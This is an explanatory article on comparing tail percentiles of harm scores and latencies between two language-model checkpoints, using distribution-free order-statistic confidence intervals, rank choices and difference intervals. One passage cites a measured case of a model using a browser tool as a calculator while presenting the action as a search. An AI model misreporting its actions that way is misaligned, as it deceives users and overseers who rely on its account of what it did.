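# Comparing tail percentiles of two model checkpoints with order-statistic confidence intervals

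## What a tail percentile measures and what is being compared

A tail percentile marks where the extreme end of a set of measurements begins. The 95th percentile, or p95, is the value that 95% of the measurements lie at or below. Evaluators of language models use tail percentiles to compare two checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved during or after training. The older version is the baseline and the newer one is the candidate. The evaluator runs both on a set of prompts, assigns a number to each response, and checks whether the candidate's worst responses are worse than the baseline's.

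That number may be a severity score, where a higher value means a more harmful response, or a latency, the time a user waits for the response. Higher values are worse for both. The evaluator sees only a sample, perhaps a few hundred of all the responses the model could give, so the sample's p95 will differ somewhat from the p95 of all possible responses. A confidence interval is a range of values, computed from the sample, that allows for this difference.

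### Ranks, percentiles and coverage

Suppose the baseline answers ten prompts and a grader scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. The scores, invented for illustration, are 12, 3, 41, 7, 5, 88, 9, 15, 4 and 22. In ascending order they become:

3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 22, 41, 88

Statisticians call these sorted values order statistics and write Y(r) for the r-th smallest, so Y(1) is 3 and Y(10) is 88. A quantile is a percentile with its level written as a fraction, so p95 is the 0.95 quantile. The sample quantile at level q is the order statistic whose rank is the sample size n times q, rounded up. The median has rank 5 and equals 9, and p90 has rank 9 and equals 41. Both p95 and p99 equal 88, because their products, 9.5 and 9.9, round up to rank 10. Other conventions interpolate between order statistics. The default rule in NumPy, a widely used Python library, puts p95 a little over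 halfway between the two largest scores, at 66.85, so the choice of convention alone changes p95 by about 21 points.

Let F(y) be the share of all possible responses that score at or below y. The true (population) quantile Q(q) is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least q, and the sample quantile estimates it.

Coverage is the probability, over repeated sampling, that an interval contains the true value. If the evaluator reran the evaluation many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, a method with 95% coverage would produce intervals that contain Q(q) in about 95% of the reruns. Many methods reach their stated coverage only when the scores follow a particular distribution. A distribution-free method guarantees its coverage whatever the distribution's shape. This is useful for harm scores because nobody has a good theory of what shape their distribution should have.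 Harm scores can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare only slowly as scores increase, so the largest observations lie far apart. Among the ten scores above, the highest is 47 points above the second highest, a gap wider than the range of the other nine.

### When the means agree and the tails do not

If a baseline scores 10 on 90% of its responses and 20 on the rest, and a candidate scores 4 on 90% and 74 on the rest, both have a mean of 11. Comparing only the means shows no change. If lower scores are better, the typical response has improved from 10 to 4, but p95 has worsened from 20 to 74. The choice of percentile also matters. The candidate looks better at p90 because the worst 10% of its responses lie just above that percentile.

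*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a two-line proof of the general version. For an average harm μ, a threshold τ above μ and a share α, if α times τ is below μ, some distribution of nonnegative harm has a mean of at most μ even though a share α of cases exceeds τ. The construction puts that share just above τ and everything else at zero. With a mean of 11 and a share of 10%, the threshold can be anywhere between 11 and 110, a range that extends past the top of a 100-point scale. Markov's inequality does keep the p95 of nonnegative scores at or below 20 times their mean, but here that limit is 220, which is also above the top of the scale. In real models, *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) found more than twofold differences in tail risk between models with similar average risk.

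A tail percentile can also move in the opposite direction from the exceedance rate, the share of responses that score above a fixed threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab ran a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 700 held-out harmful prompts and scored each response by the highest harm probability that a moderation classifier assigned to it in any category. Fine-tuning on safe responses cut the share of scores above 0.4 from 43.0% to 35.0%, while the p90 of the scores rose from 0.707 to 0.738. Their table has no interval for that rise of 0.031, so readers can't tell whether another 700 prompts would have reversed it. The plus-or-minus figures in other rows describe variation over three training seeds, not over the choice of prompts. For a Llama model they used the median instead, because the higher percentiles were near 1.0, the top of the scale, under every defense they tried and so could not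 separate two checkpoints.

### Latency as a safety measurement

Latency comes up in safety work mostly because of filters that screen prompts and responses. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the total delay as the sum of the times taken by the prompt filter, the model, the response filter and two network trips. These times add up because the response filter cannot start until the model has finished. Slow filters create pressure to weaken them. The same paper cites an approach that shrinks a guard model from 7 billion to 67 million parameters to reach an acceptable delay, with some loss of safety.

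Averages describe these delays badly. One version of the filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a p99 of 326, so one request in a hundred took about eight times the median or longer. The design target in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) was a p90 below 100 milliseconds, and the filter met it at every load tested, with p90 between 57 and 61. Its p99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds as traffic grew from 5 to 50 requests per second, and a release check at p90 would have missed nearly all of that growth. Some responses are slow because the model does not stop writing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) treats such runaway output as a severe behavior in its own right.

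### The population behind the percentile

For a language model, chance comes in twice. Someone draws a prompt from a distribution of prompts, and the checkpoint then samples a completion under particular settings. A scoring rule turns the pair into a number. Each checkpoint therefore has its own distribution of scores, with its own quantile at level q, and the quantity of interest is the difference

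Δ = Q_candidate(q) − Q_baseline(q)

where a positive Δ means that the tail has worsened. This is the estimand, which *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) defines as the quantity a reported score is meant to estimate. A new system prompt, sampling temperature or grader gives a new estimand, even if the checkpoints stay the same.

The difference between two percentiles is easy to confuse with a percentile of the per-prompt differences. Suppose the candidate's score rises from 5 to 88 on one prompt and falls from 88 to 5 on another, with all other scores unchanged. The sorted list stays the same, so Δ is zero at every level, yet one prompt now draws a far more harmful answer. The training method of Entesari and Fazlyab targets such per-prompt changes by limiting the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set amount relative to a reference model.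 Both comparisons are reasonable, but an interval for Δ estimates only the change in the overall distribution.

The prompt distribution causes the most trouble in practice. Evaluators often pick prompts because earlier models failed on them, so the p95 they measure is not the p95 in deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its own hard-prompt benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic." Such prompts may also be poor predictors of the direction of change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with later ChatGPT traffic for misbehaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts chosen for difficulty predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new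 model predicted it 92% of the time on the same categories. These results cover few categories and concern frequencies of disallowed content rather than percentiles, but the difficult prompts failed because their mix was unrepresentative, and that problem affects percentiles just as much.

With representative prompts, the difficulty is that misbehavior can be too rare to affect p95. The same researchers measured one misbehavior, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search, at 35 cases per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's production traffic. If nothing else in that traffic scored above zero, the severity score would be zero at every percentile up to about 99.96, and p95 would be zero for almost any two checkpoints. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) places behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages beyond the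 limit of the replay method. Evaluators use curated sets partly to have something in the tail to measure. They can do so honestly by naming the set as the population and reporting p95 of severity on prompts of that kind, gathered in that way.

A confidence interval for the p95 is meaningful when the prompts are a random sample from a larger population, or when completions vary from run to run. If the evaluator cares only about 300 fixed prompts and the checkpoint always returns the same completion to each, the p95 of those 300 scores is known exactly and has no sampling error.

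Live data are harder to compare because users react to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) separates the effect of a new model on a common set of prompts from its effect on the prompts that each model induces. In Li's example, two models both succeed on 90% of routine first requests, but one writes noticeably better drafts, so its users then ask for harder things. Its success rate on the second request is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the other model, although it is at least as good on every type of task. Latency logs from two deployments could mislead in the same way if the better checkpoint attracts longer jobs. The size of this effect in practice is unclear. In the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues estimated that their largest error from stale prompts alone would have been a factor of about 2.5, well below the errors from imperfect simulation of the model's tools.

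### Why the usual standard error fails in the tail

For a mean, the textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Quantiles have a large-sample counterpart, which Dedduwakumara and Prendergast (2017), in *Confidence Intervals for Quantiles from Histograms and Other Grouped Data*, set out before adapting it to binned data. For large n the sample quantile is roughly normal around the true one, with variance

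q(1 − q) / (n f(Q)²)

where f(Q) is the density of the scores at the quantile, that is, how thickly they lie there. For two independent samples the variances add, which yields an interval for Δ.

In the formula, √(q(1 − q)/n) is the standard deviation of the share of sampled scores that fall at or below the true Q. At q = 0.95 and n = 100 this is 2.2 percentage points, whatever the distribution of scores. Dividing by f(Q) converts percentage points into units of score. The same 2.2 percentage points cover a wider range of scores in a thin tail than where scores are dense.

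Take a heavy-tailed distribution that starts at 1 and in which the share of scores above any y is 1/y². With 100 scores the formula gives:

| Percentile | True value | Density there | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| p50 | 1.41 | 0.707 | 0.07 |
| p95 | 4.47 | 0.0224 | 0.97 |
| p99 | 10.0 | 0.002 | 5.0 |

This case is favorable because the density came from a known equation. A real evaluator has to estimate the density, and the simplest estimator counts the scores in a window and divides by n times the window's width. A window from 4 to 5 would contain 2.25 of the 100 scores on average. If it contains one, the estimated standard error of p95 is 2.2. If it contains four, the estimate is 0.54. Both counts are common, and in about one sample in ten the window is empty and the formula divides by zero. A wider window contains more scores, but the density is far from constant across it, falling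 by a factor of eight between 3 and 6.

Gaps in the middle of a distribution cause a similar problem. In *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a commercial security filter by its developers, about 90% of requests finish after one quick stage and about 10% go on to a second. The p90 is 60 milliseconds and the p95 is 571 milliseconds. Hardly any requests fall in between, so the density near p90 depends almost entirely on which side of the gap it is measured. If the share of requests going to the second stage rose to 11%, the p90 would move into the slow group.

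In simulations, the choice of density estimator strongly affects the intervals. Dedduwakumara and Prendergast tested nominal 95% intervals at p90 on four distributions, with binned data. With a plain histogram as the density estimate, coverage at n = 50 ranged from 79.8% to 92.0%. A smoother estimator, which joins the midpoints of the bars with straight lines, did well at n = 100, with coverage between 94.5% and 94.8%. But on one of the four distributions, the same estimator's coverage fell to 84.1% at n = 250, and another estimator produced intervals five times as wide as those from the other estimators on one distribution at n = 100. The evaluator would need to know the shape of the distribution to choose the right estimator, and p95 and p99 are harder cases than p90.

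The normal approximation also causes errors. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. They simulated 80,000 evaluation datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also covered it less often than their nominal level. Wilson intervals, a standard alternative for proportions, and simple Bayesian intervals performed well.

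Bowyer and colleagues' experiments cover means, proportions and F1 scores (a measure that combines two kinds of classification error), but not percentiles. The closest link is the exceedance rate, the share of scores above p95, because it is a proportion. Their 92.5% coverage figure is an average over true accuracies drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so it includes many middle values where the interval performs well. For a true rate of 5%, a direct binomial calculation gives the same interval about 88% coverage with 100 items. With 30 items, there is a 21% chance of seeing no exceedances, in which case the interval shrinks to the single point zero. A plus-or-minus interval for p95 also relies on a normal approximation and needs a density estimate as well, so there is little reason to expect it to do better, though how much worse it does will depend on the tail.

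## An interval for one checkpoint's percentile from ranked scores

Sorted scores can serve as the ends of a confidence interval for a percentile, without a density estimate or normal approximation. Goldman and Kaplan (2016), in *Fractional order statistic approximation for nonparametric conditional quantile inference*, trace such intervals to Thompson's (1936) *On Confidence Ranges for the Median and Other Expectation Distributions for Populations*. The early proofs assumed that the population had a continuous density. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, assumed only a continuous distribution function F, meaning that no single score has positive probability. They then modified the interval so that it holds for any distribution.

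### From a count to a coverage probability

Suppose the evaluator draws n independent scores from one checkpoint and no two of them tie. Let Q be the true quantile at level q, and let B be the number of scores at or below Q. The evaluator can't observe B, because Q is unknown, but its distribution follows from the definitions. Each score falls at or below Q with probability q, independently of the others, so B is binomial with n trials and success probability q:

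P(B = k) = C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Now pick two ranks r < s. The order statistic Y(r) lies at or below Q exactly when at least r scores do, which means B ≥ r. Likewise, Y(s) lies above Q exactly when fewer than s scores are at or below Q, which means B ≤ s − 1. So the interval from Y(r) to Y(s) contains Q when B is between r and s − 1, and its coverage is

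P(Y(r) ≤ Q ≤ Y(s)) = P(B = r) + P(B = r + 1) + … + P(B = s − 1)

For example, ten outputs from a checkpoint have severity scores 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 22, 41 and 88. For the checkpoint's median, B has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. The interval from Y(2) to Y(9), here 4 to 41, misses the median only if B is 0, 1, 9 or 10. This has probability 22/1024, so the coverage is 97.9%.

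With tied scores the sum becomes a lower limit on the coverage, provided that the interval includes its endpoints.

### Why the shape cancels and dependence does not

In general, the probability that an order statistic Y(k) is at or below a value x depends on the shape of the distribution. MIT's *Order Statistics, Quantiles, and Sample Quantiles* gives this probability as that of k or more successes in n trials, each with success probability F(x). Calculating it for a severity of 60 therefore requires knowing F(60). At x = Q, however, F(x) equals q by the definition of the quantile, so the calculation requires no other information about F.

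Goldman and Kaplan derive the same result using the probability integral transform. Replacing each score y with F(y) turns the scores into draws from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, whatever F is. The r-th smallest of n uniform draws follows a beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r, and the probability that it falls below q is the same binomial tail probability.

Means have no such interval. Jang and Candès (2024), in *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression*, recall a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage: unless one restricts the class of distributions, no bounded interval for a mean can guarantee its coverage. The reason is that two distributions can be almost impossible to tell apart from samples and still have very different means. If one request in a million took ten million seconds, the mean latency would rise by ten seconds, yet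 a sample of 100 requests would almost never contain the slow one. The p90 would hardly move. (A severity score capped at 100 is already a restriction, so means of such scores do have guaranteed intervals.)

The shape of the score distribution affects the interval's endpoints but not its coverage. The endpoints are scores, so they are farther apart where scores are sparse. In the heavy-tailed example in which the share of scores above y is 1/y², the true p90 is 3.16. With 100 scores, the order statistics Y(84) and Y(96) typically fall near 2.4 and 4.5, so the interval reaches about twice as far above the true value as below it, even though the method does not assume a long upper tail.

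The interval's coverage does depend on the scores being independent, because the binomial distribution of B follows from independence. Suppose 100 scores are really ten independent scores, each repeated ten times with negligible variation. Then B is always a multiple of ten, so the interval from Y(84) to Y(96) covers p90 only if B is 90, which happens when exactly nine of the ten independent scores are at or below Q. The probability of this is 38.7%, compared with 95.6% for 100 independent scores. The evaluator could not tell from the interval alone that its coverage was this low.

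The scores must be independent, but they don't need identical distributions as long as they share the percentile being estimated. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2024) prove this for the median in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, and the counting argument extends it to any other quantile. Prompts about malware and prompts about self-harm are unlikely to share a p90, but if the evaluator samples prompts at random from the whole mixture, every score has the mixture's distribution and the proof applies. If the evaluator instead fixes the number of prompts per category in proportion to the mixture, B, the number of scores below the true percentile, varies less than a binomial count does, so the interval is conservative.

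### Choosing the ranks

For p90 with 100 scores, B has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 3. An equal-tailed 95% interval allows at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true percentile on each side. The lower rank r is the largest rank for which P(B ≤ r − 1) is at most 2.5%. Since P(B ≤ 83) is 2.06% and P(B ≤ 84) is 3.99%, r is 84. The upper rank s is the smallest rank for which P(B ≥ s) is at most 2.5%. Since P(B ≥ 96) is 2.37% and P(B ≥ 95) is 5.76%, s is 96.

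| Ranks | Coverage | Chance that p90 lies below the interval | Chance that p90 lies above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 and 96 | 95.57% | 2.06% | 2.37% |
| 85 and 97 | 95.23% | 3.99% | 0.78% |
| 85 and 96 | 93.64% | 3.99% | 2.37% |
| 84 and 97 | 97.16% | 2.06% | 0.78% |

Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, tabulated this case for engineers who simulate nuclear plants with uncertain inputs. Their coverages agree with the binomial sums above. They suggest starting from the rank of the point estimate and stepping outward until the coverage reaches the target, and they single out ranks 85 and 97. The interval between those ranks is five times as likely to miss the true percentile on one side as on the other.

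OpenTURNS's *Exact quantile confidence interval based on order statistics*, part of the documentation of a software library for uncertainty analysis, describes two other rules for choosing the ranks. Among pairs with at least the nominal coverage, one rule picks the smallest rank difference s − r and the other picks the lowest coverage. For p90 with 100 scores and a nominal level of 95%, the smallest rank difference is 12, because pairs 11 apart reach at most 93.64% coverage. Two pairs with that difference qualify, 84 with 96 and 85 with 97. The coverage rule picks 85 and 97, because their coverage of 95.23% is the closest available above 95%.

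The pair 84 and 96 is usually the better choice when high scores are bad and rare. Moving both ranks up by one, to 85 and 97, usually lengthens the interval, because the added gap between Y(96) and Y(97) is wider than the dropped gap between Y(84) and Y(85). In the heavy-tailed example, the typical length grows from about 2.1 to 2.5 and coverage falls slightly. An evaluator who mainly fears understating the tail might still accept the longer interval, since the true p90 lies above it less than 1% of the time.

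Whichever rule evaluators use, they have to fix the ranks before anyone looks at the scores. An evaluator who computes both intervals and reports the shorter one no longer has the coverage of either. Both intervals contain the range from Y(85) to Y(96), so the reported interval is only guaranteed that range's coverage of 93.64%.

A release check often needs only one end of the interval. For an upper bound on p90 with at least 95% confidence, the evaluator uses Y(s), where s is the smallest rank for which P(B ≤ s − 1) is at least 95%. That rank is again 96, which gives 97.6% confidence. If Y(96) is below a severity limit fixed in advance, the evaluator can state with that confidence that the true p90 is also below the limit. For a lower bound, the evaluator uses Y(85), which gives 96.0% confidence.

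Future values can exceed an upper bound on a percentile, and the bound does not show by how much. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 samples of 58 values from a lognormal distribution whose true p95 was 27.73. The largest value exceeded 27.73 in 949 of the samples, as the formula predicts. In 224 of them, it also exceeded 44.99, the largest value in the sample they had drawn first. A checkpoint can therefore produce responses much worse than the upper bound on its p95.

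The same paper shows how unstable the upper end becomes when it has to be the sample maximum. For p95 with 100 lognormal values, it uses ranks 91 and 100, which have 96.6% coverage. Over four simulated samples, the lower ends stayed between 22.48 and 25.21, while the upper ends were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05. All four intervals contained 27.73, but one extreme draw alone made one of them more than twice as long as another.

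### Changing the scale

An evaluator may prefer to work with the logarithm of latency, or may suspect that a grader's step from 80 to 90 means more than its step from 10 to 20. Neither affects the interval's coverage. Applying a strictly increasing, continuous function g to the scores preserves their order, so the r-th smallest transformed score is g(Y(r)) and the quantile of the transformed scores is g(Q). Since Y(r) ≤ Q ≤ Y(s) holds exactly when g(Y(r)) ≤ g(Q) ≤ g(Y(s)), the two intervals cover their targets in the same samples. Taking logs, computing the interval and converting back gives the original endpoints.

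The plus-or-minus interval, by contrast, depends on the scale of the scores. In the heavy-tailed example with 100 scores, the large-sample formula with the true density puts p90 between 2.23 and 4.09 if the sample quantile equals the true value. Applying the same formula to log scores and converting back gives 2.36 to 4.24. An analyst would have to justify the choice of scale, which the rank-based interval doesn't require. This is an advantage for severity scores, because the rank-based interval uses only the grader's ordering of the responses and not the distances between its scores.

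### Interpolating between ranks

Because the interval's endpoints are whole ranks, only some coverage levels are possible. For the median of ten scores, the four widest symmetric pairs of ranks give coverage of 99.8%, 97.9%, 89.1% and 65.6%, none of which is close to 95%. With 100 scores the steps are smaller, but moving one endpoint by one rank in the table above still changes the coverage by 1.6 or 1.9 percentage points.

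Paul and Kuchibhotla note that exact coverage at any other level requires randomization. For p90, the evaluator could report the interval from rank 84 to rank 96 with probability 0.7 and from rank 85 to rank 96 otherwise, for an average coverage of 95%. Two people with identical data could then publish different intervals, which few readers would accept.

Interpolation is the more popular remedy. Hutson (1999), in *Calculating nonparametric confidence intervals for quantiles using fractional order statistics*, allows ranks such as 84.28. Kaplan and Hofmann (2023), in *High-order Coverage of Smoothed Bayesian Bootstrap Intervals for Population Quantiles*, write the fractional order statistic, for a whole number k and a weight ε between 0 and 1, as

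Y(k + ε) = Y(k) + ε (Y(k + 1) − Y(k))

Hutson's method treats the fractional rank k + ε as if it were a whole rank, using a beta distribution with parameters k + ε and n + 1 − k − ε, and solves for the rank that leaves exactly 2.5% in the tail. For p90 with 100 scores, the solutions are about 84.28 and 95.95. If Y(84) is 40 and Y(85) is 42, the lower end of the interval is 40.6.

Beran and Hall had proposed a similar interval in 1993, with weights from the binomial distribution. According to Goldman and Kaplan, the main difference is that the Beran–Hall interval is symmetric in the ranks, while Hutson's has equal tail probabilities and so can be computed further into the tail.

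Hutson supported the method with simulations, and Goldman and Kaplan supplied the missing theory. The beta distribution is only an approximation for a fractional rank, and they show that the resulting coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a 95% interval its leading term is

[ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂)] × 0.115 / (n q(1 − q))

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the weights at the two ends. The term is never negative, so to this order the interval covers slightly too often. It vanishes at whole ranks and grows as q approaches 1. For p90 with 100 scores it comes to 0.3 percentage points, which predicts a coverage of 95.3%. Ordinary bootstrap intervals for quantiles, by comparison, have an error that shrinks only like 1/√n.

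Goldman and Kaplan also give a calibrated version that removes the leading error term and leaves an error of order (log n)³/n^1.5. The gain is hard to judge from the formula alone, because the constants are unknown and at n = 100 the expression is about 0.1, ten times as large as 1/n. Kaplan and Hofmann obtain the same order without calibration from a smoothed Bayesian bootstrap, which puts random weights on the gaps between neighboring scores. For a 95% lower bound on p90 from 18 scores, Hutson's method gives a rank of 14.44, the calibrated version 14.77 and the bootstrap 14.58, so the three differ by at most about a third of the gap between neighboring scores.

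These results require stronger assumptions than the whole-rank interval does. The scores must be independent draws from one distribution whose density is positive at the quantile and has a continuous second derivative nearby. Scores from a grader that uses only multiples of ten violate the smoothness condition. So does a latency distribution with a gap at the percentile, like that of the security filter whose slow second stage handles about 10% of requests.

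When its conditions hold, Hutson's 95% interval has close to 95% coverage in simulations. Goldman and Kaplan drew samples of 99 values and estimated the 3.7th percentile, which is nearly the most extreme level that 99 values allow and, by symmetry, is as hard to estimate as the 96.3rd. Hutson's interval covered the true percentile 95.1% of the time for a normal distribution and 95.0% for the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. An interval from the normal approximation, with an estimated density, covered it 92.5% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. Its coverage was low in the Cauchy case because it was far too narrow, with a median length of 18.9 against 39.4 for Hutson's.

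Slightly further out, interpolation stops working because the upper end requires Y(n + 1), a score beyond the largest one observed. With 100 scores and 2.5% in each tail, this happens just above p96, and intervals with whole ranks have the same limit. Goldman and Kaplan's software switches to a different approximation at that point. They also mention a more cautious option, which is to replace the missing order statistic with the highest possible score, if it is known. On a severity scale of 0 to 100, the upper end becomes 100, which is valid but gives the evaluator no information about how bad the tail is. Nagaraja and Nagaraja (2020), in *Distribution‐free Approximate Methods for Constructing Confidence Intervals for Quantiles*, extend another approximate method that still yields an interval for more extreme quantiles with few observations. In their simulations, it performed about as well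 as linear interpolation, with slightly wider intervals.

Interpolation also makes the interval depend on the scale of the scores. For p95 with 100 scores, Hutson's upper rank is about 99.26. If the two slowest requests took 2 and 8 seconds, interpolating in seconds puts the upper end at 3.6 seconds, while interpolating in log seconds puts it at 2.9 seconds.

The strongest objection to interpolation is that it adds no new guaranteed coverage level. In *What Do Interpolated Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Population Quantiles Guarantee?*, Zhang and Frey (2017) found the lowest coverage an interpolated interval can have if the distribution may be anything. It depends on two whole-rank intervals, the narrowest one that contains the interpolated interval (outer) and the widest one that fits inside it (inner). The lowest coverage is either that of the inner interval or that of the outer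 interval after removing whichever of its two end gaps is more likely to contain the quantile. Both levels are already available from whole-rank intervals.

For p90 with 100 scores, the outer ranks are 84 and 96 and the inner ranks are 85 and 95. The inner interval covers the true p90 90.3% of the time. The outer interval without its upper gap covers it 92.2% of the time, and this figure applies with Hutson's weights. One distribution that attains it has just under 90% of responses scoring below 20 and the rest between 70 and 71, so the true p90 is at least 70. If 95 of the 100 scores fall in the low group, Y(95) is below 20 and Y(96) is about 70. The interpolated upper end is then at most about 68, so the interval misses the true p90. The outer interval would have ended at Y(96) and covered it.

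Goldman and Kaplan's result is compatible with this because they fix a smooth distribution and let n grow, while Zhang and Frey fix n and look for the worst distribution. Which result matters depends on whether the evaluator can justify assuming that the distribution is smooth near the percentile, which would be hard for harm scores that cluster at a few values.

In this example, interpolation removes only about a quarter of a gap from the lower end of the interval and a twentieth of a gap from the upper end, out of twelve gaps in all, and it lowers the guaranteed coverage from 95.6% to 92.2%. For a severity score with 100 or more items, whole ranks are the better default. Interpolation shortens the interval more when the sample is small or the percentile is close to the sample maximum, because a single gap can then make up much of the interval. But in those cases the evaluator also has the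 fewest scores for checking that the distribution is smooth.

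## Subtracting two intervals to compare checkpoints with guaranteed coverage

Separate intervals for the two checkpoints do not yet answer the evaluator's question, which concerns the difference Δ = Q_candidate(q) − Q_baseline(q). The simplest way to get an interval for Δ is to subtract the endpoints of one interval from the opposite endpoints of the other. If the baseline's interval runs from L_b to U_b and the candidate's from L_c to U_c, the difference interval is

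[L_c − U_b, U_c − L_b]

The lower end of the interval for the difference is the candidate's lower limit minus the baseline's upper limit, and the upper end is the candidate's upper limit minus the baseline's lower limit. Hettmansperger (1984), in *Two‐Sample Inference Based on One‐Sample Sign Statistics*, constructed such intervals for the difference between two medians. The same construction works for any other percentile.

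### Why the interval covers the true difference

Suppose both one-sample intervals contain their true quantiles:

L_c ≤ Q_c ≤ U_c and L_b ≤ Q_b ≤ U_b

Changing the signs in the baseline's inequalities reverses them, so −U_b ≤ −Q_b ≤ −L_b. Adding these to the candidate's inequalities gives

L_c − U_b ≤ Q_c − Q_b ≤ U_c − L_b

so the difference interval contains Δ. This step involves no probability and no assumption about the shape of either distribution. The difference interval therefore covers Δ at least as often as both one-sample intervals cover their own quantiles.

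If the two samples are independent, the probability that both intervals cover their true percentiles is the product of their coverages. Two 95% intervals therefore guarantee only 90.25% coverage for the difference. To guarantee 95%, each interval needs coverage of at least √0.95, or about 97.47%. Pereira, de Campos and Polpo (2012) use the same product in *Confidence Statements for Ordering Quantiles* to attach a confidence level to joint statements about several populations.

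The product rule fails if the samples depend on each other, as they may when both checkpoints answer the same prompts. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability of at least one miss is still at most the sum of the two miss probabilities, whatever the dependence, so two 97.5% intervals guarantee 95% coverage. *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2014) describes this method for readers who want to compare two published estimates without knowing their correlation.

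The two requirements differ by only 0.03 percentage points, so evaluators lose almost nothing by always using 97.5%. The scores within each sample must still be independent.

### An example with 100 scores per checkpoint

For p90 with 100 scores, a 97.5% interval with equal tails allows a miss probability of 1.25% on each side. The number of scores at or below the true p90 is 82 or fewer with probability 1.00%, and 97 or more with probability 0.78%. The interval therefore runs from the 83rd to the 97th smallest score and has 98.2% coverage. The two checkpoints' intervals both contain their true p90s with probability at least 96.4% under any dependence between the samples, and 96.5% if the samples are independent.

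Ranks 84 and 97 would give 97.16% coverage, which is slightly too low to use them for both checkpoints. An evaluator could use them for one checkpoint and keep ranks 83 and 97 for the other, with joint coverage of 95.4%, as long as they decide which checkpoint gets which ranks before seeing the data.

Suppose that the scores are latencies in seconds, and that sorting them gives these invented values:

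| Rank | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 84 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 90 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 96 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 97 | 7.2 | 11.0 |

The sample p90 rose from 5.0 to 7.0 seconds. The difference interval runs from 5.2 − 7.2 = −2.0 to 11.0 − 4.0 = 7.0 seconds, so the data are compatible with anything from a 2-second improvement to a 7-second slowdown. Its length, 9.0 seconds, is the sum of the lengths of the two one-sample intervals, 3.2 and 5.8.

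In this example, a 40% rise in the sample p90 is therefore not enough to show that the candidate is slower. If every candidate response had taken another 2.1 seconds, the sample p90 would have been 9.1 seconds and the interval would have run from 0.1 to 9.1. The candidate's sample p90 must be about 80% higher than the baseline's for the interval to exclude zero.

### An interval for the ratio

Evaluators often state latency limits as percentages, which call for the ratio Q_candidate/Q_baseline. If all scores are positive, the same method works on their logarithms. The interval for the difference between the log quantiles is

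[log L_c − log U_b, log U_c − log L_b]

and exponentiating both ends gives

[L_c / U_b, U_c / L_b]

The guaranteed coverage is the same as before. In the example, the ratio of the sample p90s is 1.40, and the interval runs from 5.2/7.2 = 0.72 to 11.0/4.0 = 2.75. The true p90 may have fallen by as much as 28% or nearly tripled.

The ratio interval lies above 1 exactly when the difference interval lies above 0, because both require L_c to exceed U_b. With severity scores, if the evaluator trusts only the grader's ordering of responses, the size of a difference in points means little, but the conclusion that the tail has worsened would still hold under any increasing change of scale.

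Price and Bonett (2002), in *Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Difference and Ratio of Medians*, explain that the classic nonparametric intervals for comparing medians require the two distributions to have the same shape, or the distributions of the logs in the case of a ratio. Their method drops this requirement, but its coverage is guaranteed only as the samples become large. The subtracted interval needs neither identical shapes nor large samples, but it is longer.

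### Overlapping intervals as a test

The difference interval excludes zero exactly when the two one-sample intervals do not overlap. Hettmansperger studied the test that rejects equal medians when the two intervals do not overlap.

For p90, the test with ranks 83 and 97 reduces to a count. Suppose the evaluator ranks all 200 scores together and there are no ties. The candidate's interval lies above the baseline's exactly when at least 18 of the 21 highest scores come from the candidate. In that case, the lowest 179 scores include at most 82 from the candidate and at least 97 from the baseline, so the candidate's Y(83) is above the baseline's Y(97).

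If the samples are independent and the checkpoints have identical score distributions, the 21 highest scores are equally likely to be any 21 of the 200. The probability that at least 18 of them come from the candidate is 0.041%, and the probability that at least 18 come from the same checkpoint, whichever one it is, is 0.08%. Tableman and Hettmansperger (1986), in *A Large Deviations Result and Bahadur Efficiency of Two-Sample Tests*, derive the general formula for these probabilities, which depends only on the ranks and the sample sizes.

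Requiring two 95% intervals to be disjoint is a much stricter test than one at the 5% level, although many readers expect them to be equivalent. With ranks 84 and 96, which give 95.6% coverage for each checkpoint, the intervals are disjoint when at least 17 of the 21 highest scores come from the same checkpoint. If both checkpoints have the same score distribution, this happens 0.46% of the time, or about once in 220 comparisons, rather than the once in 20 that a 5% test would give.

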